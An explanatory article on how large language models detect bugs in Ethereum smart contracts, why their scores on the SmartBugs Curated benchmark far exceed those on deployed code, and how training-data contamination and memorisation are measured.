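# Why language models score higher on well-known vulnerable smart contracts than on real-world code

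## Smart contracts, their bugs and how detection is scored

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. It runs when someone sends it a transaction. It can hold money and pay it out without a bank, so a bug can let a stranger take all of it. Large language models such as GPT-4 can read a contract's code and report bugs in it. Researchers often test them on small public collections of contracts with known bugs.

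Models tend to score much higher on those well-known contracts than on real-world contracts. In *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts*, Salzano, Antenucci and colleagues (2026) measured an average F1 score (defined below) for GPT-4o of 31.81% on a well-known collection and 1.9% on 400 contracts from the Ethereum blockchain. Buyers of security audits and developers who check their code with a model need to know which score applies to their contracts, and people who assess AI capabilities need to know how well benchmark scores predict performance on live contracts.

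### Public code that is hard to change

Ethereum is the most widely used platform for smart contracts, and most developers write for it in Solidity, a language that resembles JavaScript. A compiler translates the Solidity source into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network's computers execute. Anyone can see the bytecode on the blockchain, but the source is public only if the developer publishes it, usually on Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum. Many developers do, because users want to know what a program will do with their money. *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux and Abreu, 2019) looked up 2,263,096 contract addresses on Etherscan and found the source for 972,975 of them, or 43%.

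Nobody can edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. Developers who expect to need changes can add a proxy, a second contract that receives users' transactions and forwards them to the current version of the code. Without a proxy, developers fix a bug by deploying a new contract and moving users to it, ideally before an attacker finds the bug in the public source code.

### Reentrancy in ten lines

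The most famous smart contract bug is reentrancy. In 2016 an attacker used it to take about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The function below has the bug. It belongs to a contract that records each user's deposits in `balances`. `msg.sender` is the address calling the function.

```solidity
1   function withdraw() public {
2       // look up the caller's deposit
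3       uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
4       require(amount > 0);
5       // pay the caller
6       (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
7       require(ok);
8       // clear the caller's balance
9       balances[msg.sender] = 0;
10  }
```

The contract is vulnerable because line 6 pays the caller before line 9 sets the caller's balance to zero. If the caller is itself a contract, sending it ether (Ethereum's currency) also runs some of its code, and that code can call `withdraw` again. Suppose the contract holds 10 ether, of which an attacker deposited 1. The attacker's contract calls `withdraw`, line 3 reads a balance of 1, and line 6 pays out 1 ether. The payment triggers the attacker's code, which calls `withdraw` a second time. Line 9 has not run yet, so line 3 reads a balance of 1 again and line 6 pays again. After ten payments the contract is empty. The attacker's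 code then stops calling `withdraw`, and the ten unfinished calls complete one after another, each setting the attacker's balance to zero.

The repair is to move the update ahead of the payment:

```solidity
1   function withdraw() public {
2       // look up the caller's deposit
3       uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
4       require(amount > 0);
5       // clear the caller's balance
6       balances[msg.sender] = 0;
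7       // pay the caller
8       (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
9       require(ok);
10  }
```

Now a second call reads a balance of 0, and line 4 stops it. If the payment fails, an honest user loses nothing, because `require(ok)` cancels the whole transaction, including the change on line 6.

Both versions contain exactly the same statements, so a detector that only looks for a risky `call` will flag both. The order of the statements determines whether the contract is vulnerable, unless it has another defence, such as a lock that rejects a second entry while the first is still running. The safe order also appears in deployed code. Salzano and colleagues show a contract named `Store` whose payout function sets the caller's balance to zero, sends the money, and restores the balance if the sending fails. ZEUS, an older analysis tool, had reported an unchecked call in this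 contract, although an `if` statement checks that call.

### The DASP categories and SmartBugs Curated

Most of the studies sort bugs by the DASP Top 10, a list from the Decentralized Application Security Project. Wong (2018) announced the list in *Decentralized Application Security Project* after a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference. He and a colleague had picked the bugs they considered most damaging or surprising, from both live contracts and private audits. The table gives the categories in DASP's order. Its last two columns give the counts that *SmartBugs* (Ferreira, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports for SmartBugs Curated, the collection that much of the research relies on.

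| Category | What goes wrong | Contracts | Labelled bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | An outside contract calls back in before the first call has updated the records. | 31 | 32 |
| Access control | People other than the owner can use a function meant for the owner. | 17 | 19 |
| Arithmetic | A number passes the limit of its type and wraps around. | 14 | 24 |
| Unchecked low-level calls | A call such as `send()` fails, and the contract carries on as if it had worked. | 53 | 78 |
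| Denial of service | A function comes to need more computation than the network allows, so it always fails. | 6 | 7 |
| Bad randomness | The contract draws its "random" numbers from values that others can predict or influence. | 8 | 30 |
| Front running | Someone sees a pending transaction and gets their own in first. | 4 | 7 |
| Time manipulation | The outcome depends on a block's timestamp, which the block's producer can shift a little. | 5 | 7 |
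| Short addresses | Ethereum pads an argument that is too short, which alters the data. | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown unknowns | This category takes everything else; SmartBugs Curated calls it "other". | 3 | 3 |

The DASP list was last updated in 2018, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Automated Analysis Tools for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2023), and is partly out of date. Solidity has since dealt with much of the arithmetic category. In older versions, adding 250 and 250 in an 8-bit number silently gives 244, whereas from version 0.8.0 on it aborts the transaction. The 2026 ranking by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, has access control first, faulty business logic second, price feed manipulation third and reentrancy only eighth, according to the audit firm Zealynx. DASP has no separate category for business logic or price feed manipulation.

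SmartBugs Curated is a curated dataset, meaning a small collection of contracts that its makers chose because they contain known bugs. They gave each contract a label recording which bug it has and where. The first version, in 2019, had 69 contracts. The 2020 version was twice as large, and nearly all the growth was in reentrancy (from 7 contracts to 31) and unchecked calls (from 5 to 53). Ferreira and colleagues give the new total as 143, but their category counts add up to 142, and later papers use both figures. The contracts are short, averaging 64 lines, and the five in the time-manipulation category average 20. In *Consolidation of Ground Truth Sets for Weakness Detection in Smart Contracts* (2023), di Angelo and Salzer found that 16 of the 145 assessments they extracted from the set duplicated another.

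It is less clear how many of these contracts were ever deployed. Durieux and Abreu took 80% of the first 69 from GitHub repositories, including teaching collections, and Salzano and colleagues describe most of the full set as benchmarks rather than real deployments. But di Angelo and Salzer call it a mixture of crafted and deployed code, and Ferreira and colleagues name both GitHub and the Ethereum network as main sources for the enlarged version. It is fair to say that most contracts in the 2019 version were never deployed, but this is less certain for the additions.

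The dataset is popular. Its paper met Salzano and colleagues' requirement of more than 200 citations. The dataset is also used for more than finding bugs. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) describes an experiment that used it to study tools that repair contracts.

Every contract in the set has a bug, so testers get their negative examples by treating each category separately. A contract labelled for reentrancy, for example, counts as clean for time manipulation. This works only if the labellers missed nothing. An alternative is to write clean contracts on purpose. *A Framework and DataSet for Bugs in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Xiao and Luo, 2020) does this, providing both a buggy and a bug-free example for each kind of bug.

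### Five scores from one table

In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) repeated an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 each of 142 contracts from SmartBugs Curated, asked about nine DASP categories, and ran the whole set five times. The paper reports rates, so the whole numbers below are a reconstruction that approximates its rates for reentrancy.

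| | Contracts with a reentrancy label | Contracts without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reports reentrancy | 30 true positives (TP) | 48 false positives (FP) |
| GPT-4 reports no reentrancy | 1 false negative (FN) | 63 true negatives (TN) |

All five of the usual scores come from these four cells.

| Score | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real bugs that the detector reports | TP / (TP + FN) | 30 / 31 = 0.97 |
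| Precision | Share of reports that are real bugs | TP / (TP + FP) | 30 / 78 = 0.38 |
| Specificity | Share of bug-free items that the detector leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 63 / 111 = 0.57 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 60 / 109 = 0.55 |
| Youden's J | How far the detector beats guessing | Recall + specificity − 1 | 0.97 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.54 |

The results are within 0.02 of the published values. GPT-4 found nearly every reentrancy bug, but it also flagged 43% of the contracts that had no reentrancy label. This share is the false-positive rate, which equals one minus specificity.

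F1 is the most common headline figure, but it can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that reports reentrancy in all 142 contracts without reading any of them has a recall of 1 and a precision of 31/142, or 0.22, which gives an F1 of 0.36. Its specificity is 0, so its J is also 0, the same as for a coin toss. Iuliano and colleagues added J to the original study's measures to make the trade-off between bugs caught and false alarms easier to see.

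Most papers then average over the categories. A macro average gives every category equal weight, so the single short-addresses contract counts as much as all 53 contracts with unchecked calls combined. GPT-4's recall of 0.80 on short addresses means only that it found the bug in that one contract in four of five runs. A micro average pools the counts from all categories first, so the large categories dominate the result.

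### What counts as a hit

Whether an answer counts as correct depends on how precisely it has to locate the bug. At contract level, a detector scores a hit on the faulty example above if it reports reentrancy anywhere in the file, even if it gives the wrong reason. At function level, it has to name `withdraw`. At line level, it has to point to the labeled line. If the label is on line 6, the payment, a detector that points to the late update on line 9 scores a miss even though it has correctly identified the bug.

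Salzano and colleagues surveyed developers and researchers about the three levels. Of the 62 whose answers they kept, 67.7% gave line-level labels the top mark for usefulness, against 21.0% for function-level labels and 9.7% for contract-level labels. Models also score lower when they have to identify the vulnerable lines. Chen and colleagues, who asked for one yes or no per category for each contract, got an average recall of 83.6% from GPT-4o on SmartBugs Curated. Salzano and colleagues asked the same model for the vulnerable lines and got 47.67%. They also used a different prompt, so the stricter scoring may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o miscounted lines, sometimes giving a number beyond the end of the file, so they had it quote the vulnerable line and used a script to find the number.

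### Contamination and the knowledge cutoff

A language model learns from large amounts of text and code, much of it from the public web. Contamination means that this training data included items from the test, their labels, or write-ups about them. The model may then answer by memorisation, recalling the right answer without working it out from the code. Contamination does not prove memorisation, since a model can still find a bug by analysis when the contract was in its training data.

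Language models may well have seen SmartBugs Curated in training, since it is public on GitHub and its files contain the answers. According to the project's description (SmartBugs, 2022), a comment at the top of each contract lists the vulnerable lines, and another comment at each of those lines names the vulnerability category. Chen and colleagues, and later Iuliano and colleagues, deleted all comments before giving the contracts to a model. This keeps the answers out of the prompt but doesn't change what the model may have read in training.

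The simplest safeguard is to test a model on code whose bugs became public after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model is unlikely to have seen those bugs in training. SmartBugs Curated is too old for this test. Its enlarged version came out in 2020, before the cutoff of even the first model behind ChatGPT, and many of its contracts had already been online in other collections for years.

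## Results on textbook contracts compared with deployed contracts

On SmartBugs Curated, GPT-4 catches nearly nine in ten of the labelled bugs (recall), but only about one in four of its reports is correct (precision). Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, measured an average recall of 0.88 and an average precision of 0.23. Iuliano and colleagues later repeated the test with the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results, 0.90 and 0.24.

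### GPT-4 and newer open models on SmartBugs Curated

Chen and colleagues gave the model the names of nine DASP categories and told it to check a contract for all nine, thinking step by step. The model answered in free text. In a separate session, they had it convert that text into a 1 or a 0 for each category.

GPT-4 raised 375 false alarms on the 142 contracts, an average of 2.6 per contract. Chen and colleagues checked them by hand and attributed 191 to the model misunderstanding what a variable or function does. In one contract, GPT-4 warned that adding `msg.value` to a balance could overflow. `msg.value` is the amount of ether the caller sends, and all the ether in existence is far below the maximum value of a 256-bit number. Another 124 false alarms concerned safeguards the contract did not need. For example, the model reported an overflow risk when contracts lacked SafeMath, a library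 of checked arithmetic, even if they did no arithmetic.

GPT-4's answers also varied from run to run. When Chen and colleagues gave it the same 50 contracts five times, it returned fully consistent results for only 29.

Conventional analysis tools beat GPT-4 on much of this dataset. Oyente, a tool that explores a program's possible execution paths, had an F1 of 0.88 on reentrancy, against 0.50 for GPT-4. GPT-4 came first in two of the seven categories that at least one of the 14 conventional tools could handle. These were denial of service and front running, where all the tools did poorly and GPT-4's F1 was only 0.13 and 0.16 respectively.

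Iuliano and colleagues also ran the same prompts on four open models. The table compares them with the GPT models. All scores are macro averages over the nine categories. The J values in the first three rows and every value in the last row were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Tested by | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chen and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
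| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | Chen and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | Iuliano and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Iuliano and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Iuliano and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| RWKV-7 | Iuliano and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
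| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Iuliano and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Report every bug in every contract | | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the F1 score a program can get on this dataset without reading any code. DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores barely above that, and GPT-4 scores about twice as high.

Qwen 3.5 performs much like GPT-4. Gemma 3 has similar recall, but it flags more than half of the items that should be clean. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raise fewer false alarms but miss about 70% of the bugs. SmartBugs Curated is therefore not so easy that every model achieves high recall on it.

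The open models are small (12 to 35 billion parameters). Iuliano and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the prompt already includes an instruction to think step by step, and they could not have separated its effect from that of the model's own reasoning. The replication therefore provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

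### GPT-4o on 400 deployed contracts

Salzano and colleagues tested whether such scores carry over to contracts deployed on Ethereum. They started from the roughly 47,500 contracts that Durieux and Abreu had collected from Etherscan and run through nine analysis tools. Salzano and colleagues provisionally assigned a contract to a DASP category if at least two tools had reported that kind of bug in it. They used these assignments to draw a sample of 2,737 contracts with the same mix of categories as the full collection.

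Two researchers and a blockchain practitioner then read contracts from the sample in random order, without seeing the tools' reports. They recorded the line and category of each bug, and a second person checked the verdict. They estimate that each contract took five minutes on average. They stopped after about 1,500 contracts, having found bugs in 1,083 and none in 418. The test set for GPT-4o is a random 400 of these contracts.

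Salzano and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as an expert in smart contract security and gave it the names of the nine categories. They told it to copy out each vulnerable line with the type of bug, answer "no" if it found nothing, list both categories when it could not decide between two, and add nothing else. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. They used the same prompt on SmartBugs Curated, after deleting the comments that reveal the answers.

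The table gives line-level scores in percent. A hit requires the right line and the right category.

| Category | Curated: precision | Curated: recall | Curated: F1 | Deployed: precision | Deployed: recall | Deployed: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 20.9 | 87.9 | 33.7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Access control | 17.1 | 66.7 | 27.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 25.0 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
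| Unchecked low-level calls | 42.4 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Denial of service | 23.1 | 42.9 | 30.0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad randomness | 26.7 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Front running | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time manipulation | 33.3 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Short addresses | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **26.5** | **47.7** | **31.8** | **5.6** | **3.3** | **1.9** |

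The drop in performance is clearest for reentrancy. GPT-4o flagged 88% of the labelled reentrancy lines in SmartBugs Curated but 4% of those in the deployed contracts, where 99% of its reentrancy reports were wrong. If the deployed contracts had about 25 labelled lines and GPT-4o made more than 100 reports, a single correct report would produce those figures.

Recall fell least for unchecked calls, from 37% to 24%, although precision fell from 42% to 8%. This bug is also often visible in a single line, where the code calls `send()` and ignores the result.

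Both halves of the table use line-level scoring, so strict scoring alone can't explain the gap between them. But the deployed set has no contract-level score. GPT-4o may have identified the right kind of bug in some of these contracts but quoted the wrong line.

### Rare categories, labels and public code

A macro average over nine categories can mislead when some of them are nearly empty. Salzano and colleagues' dataset has only one short-address label, in SmartBugs Curated. GPT-4o found that bug, which adds a perfect recall score to the curated average. The deployed sample had no short-address bugs, so the 0% in the table is 0 out of 0. Excluding the short-address category from both averages lowers the curated F1 from 31.8% to 27.5% and raises the deployed F1 from 1.9% to 2.1%.

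The zeros for bad randomness and front running are also weak evidence. Outside SmartBugs Curated, the dataset has fewer than ten labels for each, so the 400 contracts can include only a few examples of either.

Pooling all the labels avoids this problem. The curated percentages are consistent with about 92 hits among 206 labelled lines, a pooled recall of 45%. The paper gives only rounded percentages for the deployed sample, but if the sample's bugs have the same mix as the rest of the dataset outside SmartBugs Curated, its pooled recall is about 4%. The gap in recall is as wide as before, so the averaging did not create it.

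A more serious worry is that some labels may mark harmless code. Arithmetic and time manipulation make up 2,303 of the 3,381 labels in the full dataset, or 68%, and GPT-4o reported almost none of them in deployed code. Many contracts read the block's timestamp, and older ones often add numbers without an overflow check. Labellers who mark every such line will record far more bugs than an auditor who marks only the lines an attacker could gain from. If GPT-4o ignored a harmless line that had been labelled as a bug, the scoring counted a miss. The paper gives no way to tell how often that happened.

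However, these two categories can't fully explain the decline, because recall also fell from 88% to 4% on reentrancy, from 67% to 0% on access control and from 43% to 1% on denial of service. Doubtful labels could explain those drops only if nearly all the labels in these three categories were wrong. That seems unlikely because two people checked each verdict, though five minutes is a short time to check a contract that averages about 300 lines.

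The selection of contracts might also have made the test harder. Salzano and colleagues sampled contracts based on what conventional tools had flagged, so their set probably contains more suspicious-looking code than Ethereum as a whole. This could increase false alarms, but it does not obviously explain why recall fell to a few percent.

Salzano and colleagues refined the prompt on 50 contracts from SmartBugs Curated, more than a third of the set on which they then reported scores. This gave the prompt an advantage on the benchmark, but probably a small one, because most of the changes they describe concern the output, such as naming the DASP categories so that the model would stop generating its own.

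GPT-4o's training data may well have included the 400 deployed contracts. Their source code was already on Etherscan when Durieux and Abreu published the collection in 2019, and the model's knowledge cutoff is October 2023. The training data is much less likely to have included a correct list of the contracts' bugs, because Salzano and colleagues released their hand-made labels in 2024. For SmartBugs Curated, code and labels had been on GitHub together for years. The main experiment therefore compares code that has widely published labels with code that lacks them, and the two sets also differ in length and complexity.

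### Fifty textbook and fifty deployed contracts from after the cutoff

To reduce the role of training data, Salzano and colleagues assembled two more sets of 50 contracts each, all of which they say were published after October 2023. The textbook set consists of vulnerable contracts from sources such as the blogging site Medium. The deployed set was drawn at random from 111,897 contracts that HajiHosseinKhani and colleagues released in 2025. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.708 on the textbook set and 0.077 on the deployed set.

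The paper reports these results as rates, but the underlying counts are easy to recover. The smallest whole numbers that fit are these:

| | Textbook contracts | Deployed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 1 |
| False alarms | 24 | 17 |
| Missed bugs | 9 | 7 |
| Precision | 40/64 = 0.625 | 1/18 = 0.056 |
| Recall | 40/49 = 0.816 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| F1 | 80/113 = 0.708 | 2/26 = 0.077 |
| Accuracy | 40/73 = 0.548 | 1/25 = 0.040 |

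The accuracy row, which gives the share of all verdicts that are right, is a useful check. The published values match 40/73 and 1/25 exactly, provided that leaving clean code alone earned no credit. Any multiple of these counts would also fit. For example, the deployed figures could come from 2 hits, 34 false alarms and 14 misses.

The deployed result is based on only eight bugs, of which GPT-4o found one. Finding one more would have doubled recall to 25%. The exact 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 8 is 0.3% to 53%, so the true recall on deployed contracts could be close to zero or around half. The interval for the textbook result, 40 out of 49, is about 68% to 91%.

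The two intervals don't overlap, though. If GPT-4o were equally good at finding bugs in both sets, a split at least this lopsided against the deployed contracts would occur about three times in 10,000. This calculation treats the bugs as independent, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is, since several bugs may be in one contract. The follow-up is still good evidence that recall was lower on the deployed set, but it gives only a poor estimate of the difference.

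The difference in precision deserves less weight. Every textbook contract had a bug, but the 50 deployed contracts had only eight labelled bugs between them, again on the smallest counts, so most had none. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms on the deployed contracts than on the textbook ones, 17 against 24. Its precision on the deployed contracts was low because it made very few correct detections.

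HajiHosseinKhani and colleagues label whole contracts, but Salzano and colleagues present the follow-up on deployed contracts as a test of line-level detection and don't explain where the line labels came from. The collection also draws on older sources, including SmartBugs Curated, so a contract from it may be older than the collection and could predate the cutoff.

GPT-4o did more than twice as well on these new textbook contracts as on SmartBugs Curated, which counts against the idea that it succeeds on textbook code only by recalling published answers. The comparison is rough, because nobody has shown that the two sets are equally hard, and a new tutorial on reentrancy usually contains much the same code as an old one.

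### One model and one prompt

Both of Salzano and colleagues' experiments used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and asked it for only a list of lines in a single answer. Neither choice favours good results. A model that may only list lines cannot reason in its answer, whereas Chen's prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, and a second session tidied up the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested how a fixed output format affects GPT-3.5 on SmartBugs Curated. With the format imposed, F1 fell in seven of the nine categories but doubled in arithmetic, and the average went from 26.0% to 25.7%. If the format affects GPT-4o similarly, it explains little of that model's low score. But the test used short contracts, and room to reason may matter more on long ones.

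Describing a bug in the prompt can make a model much more likely to find it. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 five contracts with a flaw in how they obtain prices from an outside source, a type of bug that DASP does not list. GPT-4 found the flaw in none of them without a hint, in two when the prompt named the bug, and in all five when the prompt also included a code example. Five contracts are too few to prove much, but it is plausible that more detailed prompts help.

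A larger recent study supports this. *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* (2026) describes separate prompts for 13 types of bug and reports recall of up to 0.90 on real-world contracts. Its data comprise 31,165 annotated vulnerabilities from 15 blockchains. The 0.90 is its best result, and high recall alone is easy to achieve, as the last row of the first table shows. Still, it is far above Salzano and colleagues' 3.3%, which describes one model with one general prompt and is not a general measure of what language models can do on deployed code.

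A weak prompt could explain the low recall on deployed contracts more easily than the relative drop from textbook contracts. The same model with the same prompt had a recall of 47.7% on textbook contracts and 3.3% on deployed ones, so a weak prompt would have to hurt recall much more on deployed contracts. This is possible if long contracts need more guidance. Salzano and colleagues tried several prompts during development but ran only the final one on the deployed set.

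### The same drop in conventional tools

Salzano and colleagues tested deployed contracts because Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had shown, in *Efficiently Detecting Reentrancy Vulnerabilities in Complex Smart Contracts*, that detection tools do far better on SmartBugs Curated than on real code. Wang, Chen and colleagues covered only reentrancy and tested no language models. They ran eight conventional analysers, which apply hand-written rules, explore execution paths or feed a contract many test inputs.

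On SmartBugs Curated, six of eight tools had an F1 score above 45%. On 21,212 Ethereum contracts that earlier tools had flagged for reentrancy, seven of the eight scored below 15%. On code from professionally audited applications, with 81 labelled reentrancy bugs, the best tool scored 9.26%.

The two drops have different causes. Slither, a widely used rule-based tool, still found 36 of the 41 confirmed bugs in the Ethereum collection, a recall of 88% compared with 97% on SmartBugs Curated. But its F1 fell from 47% to 0.4% because it also flagged 18,346 contracts without a confirmed bug. Almost any tool would have a low F1 on this collection, because it has only 41 confirmed bugs among 21,212 contracts. Slither's F1 would have been about 0.6% even with the recall and false-positive rate it had on SmartBugs Curated.

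In the audited applications, Slither found 8 of the 81 bugs, Mythril found 5, and the other six tools found none. Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to calls between functions or contracts, which many of these tools follow poorly or not at all. That explanation fits Slither's result but is less convincing for the four tools that produced no reentrancy reports, correct or incorrect, on the whole collection. Those tools may have failed to process the code.

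GPT-4o's result on the 400 deployed contracts resembles the results on the audited applications more than those on the Ethereum collection, because both recall and precision fell. SliSE, the tool that Wang and colleagues built to follow calls between contracts, had a recall of 97% on SmartBugs Curated, 93% on the Ethereum collection and 86% on the audited applications, so a large drop is not inevitable.

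Recalled answers can't explain why the eight conventional tools did worse on real code, because none of them learned from labelled contracts the way a language model might. But the tools' developers may have tuned their rules on the same famous examples, which would also favour textbook contracts.

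## Memorised labels and tests on code the model has not seen

Memorised labels could still explain part of GPT-4o's drop. If the model memorised some of the SmartBugs Curated labels during training, its score there overstates how well it analyses textbook contracts, and the real performance gap between textbook and deployed code is smaller than the measured one.

### How labels reach a model

The most direct route is through the comments in the dataset's own files. Salzano and colleagues reprint a file with an overflow bug, in which a comment sits directly above the vulnerable line:

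```solidity
function add(uint256 deposit) public {
    // <yes> <report> ARITHMETIC
    balance += deposit;
}
```

A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. If this file is in the training data, the model has to predict the word `ARITHMETIC` from the text above it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word more likely in that place. If the file appears often enough, the model may later produce the label when given only the code.

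Deleting the comments before a test does not undo the memorisation, because the prompt still contains the code that the model learned to connect with the label. To avoid the problem, the developer has to keep the file out of the training data, or the tester has to use other contracts.

Copies of the contracts and explanations of their bugs add to a model's exposure. Some of the contracts also appear in not-so-smart-contracts, a popular GitHub collection of vulnerable examples. Research papers print contracts with their labels, as Salzano and colleagues do with this one, and tutorials explain the same few bugs in prose. Public audit reports often describe the vulnerabilities in deployed contracts. DAppSCAN, a dataset that Salzano and colleagues describe, draws on 1,199 of these reports, and EVMbench, a 2026 test for AI agents, also uses code with published audit findings.

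It matters which of these things the training data contained, because they help a model in different ways:

| In the training data | Example | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | A deployed contract on Etherscan | The code is familiar, but the model has no answer to recall. |
| Code with its label | An annotated SmartBugs file | The model can recall the type of bug and the line. |
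| A write-up | An article about the attack on The DAO | The model can recognise the contract and recall the explanation. |

The 400 deployed contracts in Salzano and colleagues' main experiment belong mostly in the first row. Reports from nine tools on these contracts had been public for years, but they are unreliable labels, since the tools together flagged 97% of the collection. A model that recalled those reports would raise many false alarms.

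A tester can also use public code and keep only the answers private. *VEX-Bench* (2026) does this for a different task, judging whether a known flaw in a software library is exploitable in a program that uses it. The code comes from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Only three of the pull requests discuss whether the flaw is exploitable, and none contains the benchmark's answer.

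A model may not remember a label it saw in training. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured an extreme case by training a small code model directly on vulnerability labels. Adding 20% of the test items to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. But that model went through the data ten times, and its only task was to output the label. A general-purpose model usually goes through its training data once, according to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), although it sees a file more than once if the data contains many copies.

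The mistakes that models make on SmartBugs Curated also suggest that they are not just repeating memorised labels. In the replication by Iuliano and colleagues, Gemma 3 reported reentrancy in every contract with that label, but also in 75% of the contracts without it. It reported denial of service in 91% of the contracts without that label. It never found the bug in the only short-address contract, although a comment in the original file names the bug. Memorisation could still have raised the scores somewhat, because a model that has partly memorised a label may report it along with several wrong ones.

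### Naming the buggy file without seeing the code

Searching the training data is the most reliable way to check for exposure. StarCoder, an open code model, comes with a tool for this. *VulKey* (2026) describes one such search, which found that 13 of 435 test items from PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, overlapped with StarCoder's training data. Most leading developers do not disclose their training data, so testers must use indirect methods.

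One of these is to ask for the answer without showing the code. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tried this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally a model gets a bug report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. Liang and colleagues gave ten models only the bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing.

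In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and had models write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's version also occurred in the original.

| Tasks | Number | Correct file, range across models | Overlap with original function, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 34.9% |
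| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Tasks from seven other popular projects | 245 | below 53% | 13.9% |

A correct file name alone is weak evidence of memorisation. A developer who knows the web framework Django could guess that a bug report about its username validator points to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. About 27% of the reports in SWE-bench Verified contain information about the file path, but the pattern persisted when Liang and colleagues excluded those reports.

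Accuracy was about 10 points lower on a project's newer tasks than on its older ones, although knowing how the project arranges its files should help equally with both. This suggests that the models had memorised something about the particular tasks in the benchmark. It isn't proof, because newer bugs may be harder to locate. Most of the newer tasks postdate the original benchmark but not necessarily the models' knowledge cutoffs, so some of them may have been in the training data too. Accuracy fell further on other projects, but that drop is harder to interpret because their file names may be less predictable.

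This method would work badly on SmartBugs Curated. The overflow example above comes from a contract called `Overflow_Add`, so a model could work out the type of bug from the name alone.

### Completion tests and membership inference

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Liang and colleagues gave eight models the code that comes just before each fix in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3-mini exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Opus in 31.6%. Some fixes are only a line long and may be easy to guess, so without the same figures for unseen code, it is hard to know how much of this is memorisation.

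Evertz and colleagues got the opposite result on PrimeVul. They asked seven models to complete 100 functions and 100 commit messages (developers' descriptions of code changes), given the first half of each. No model completed any of them, even when a 75% match in wording counted as a success. *VEX-Bench* also reports no meaningful sign of memorisation in a completion test.

But a negative result doesn't rule out exposure. A model can have learned that a function has an overflow bug without being able to reproduce the function. Evertz and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 full commit messages, in case its safety training was suppressing recall, and it still reproduced none of the originals. It is unclear whether the test messages were among those 1,000. If they were, the test failed to detect text that the model had certainly been trained on.

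Membership inference takes a statistical approach. It estimates whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. The simplest version calculates the average loss over the text's n tokens:

L(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 for every token, and 0.11 if it is 0.9. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text, but conventional code has a low loss even if the model has never seen it, because so much other code looks the same. A variant called Min-K% therefore uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

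In a large study by Duan and colleagues, cited in *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024), these methods barely beat guessing. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find better ones. Entrants had to identify which files were in the training data of open code models. To stop entrants from relying on telltale words, the organisers kept only files that a simple word-based classifier had misclassified.

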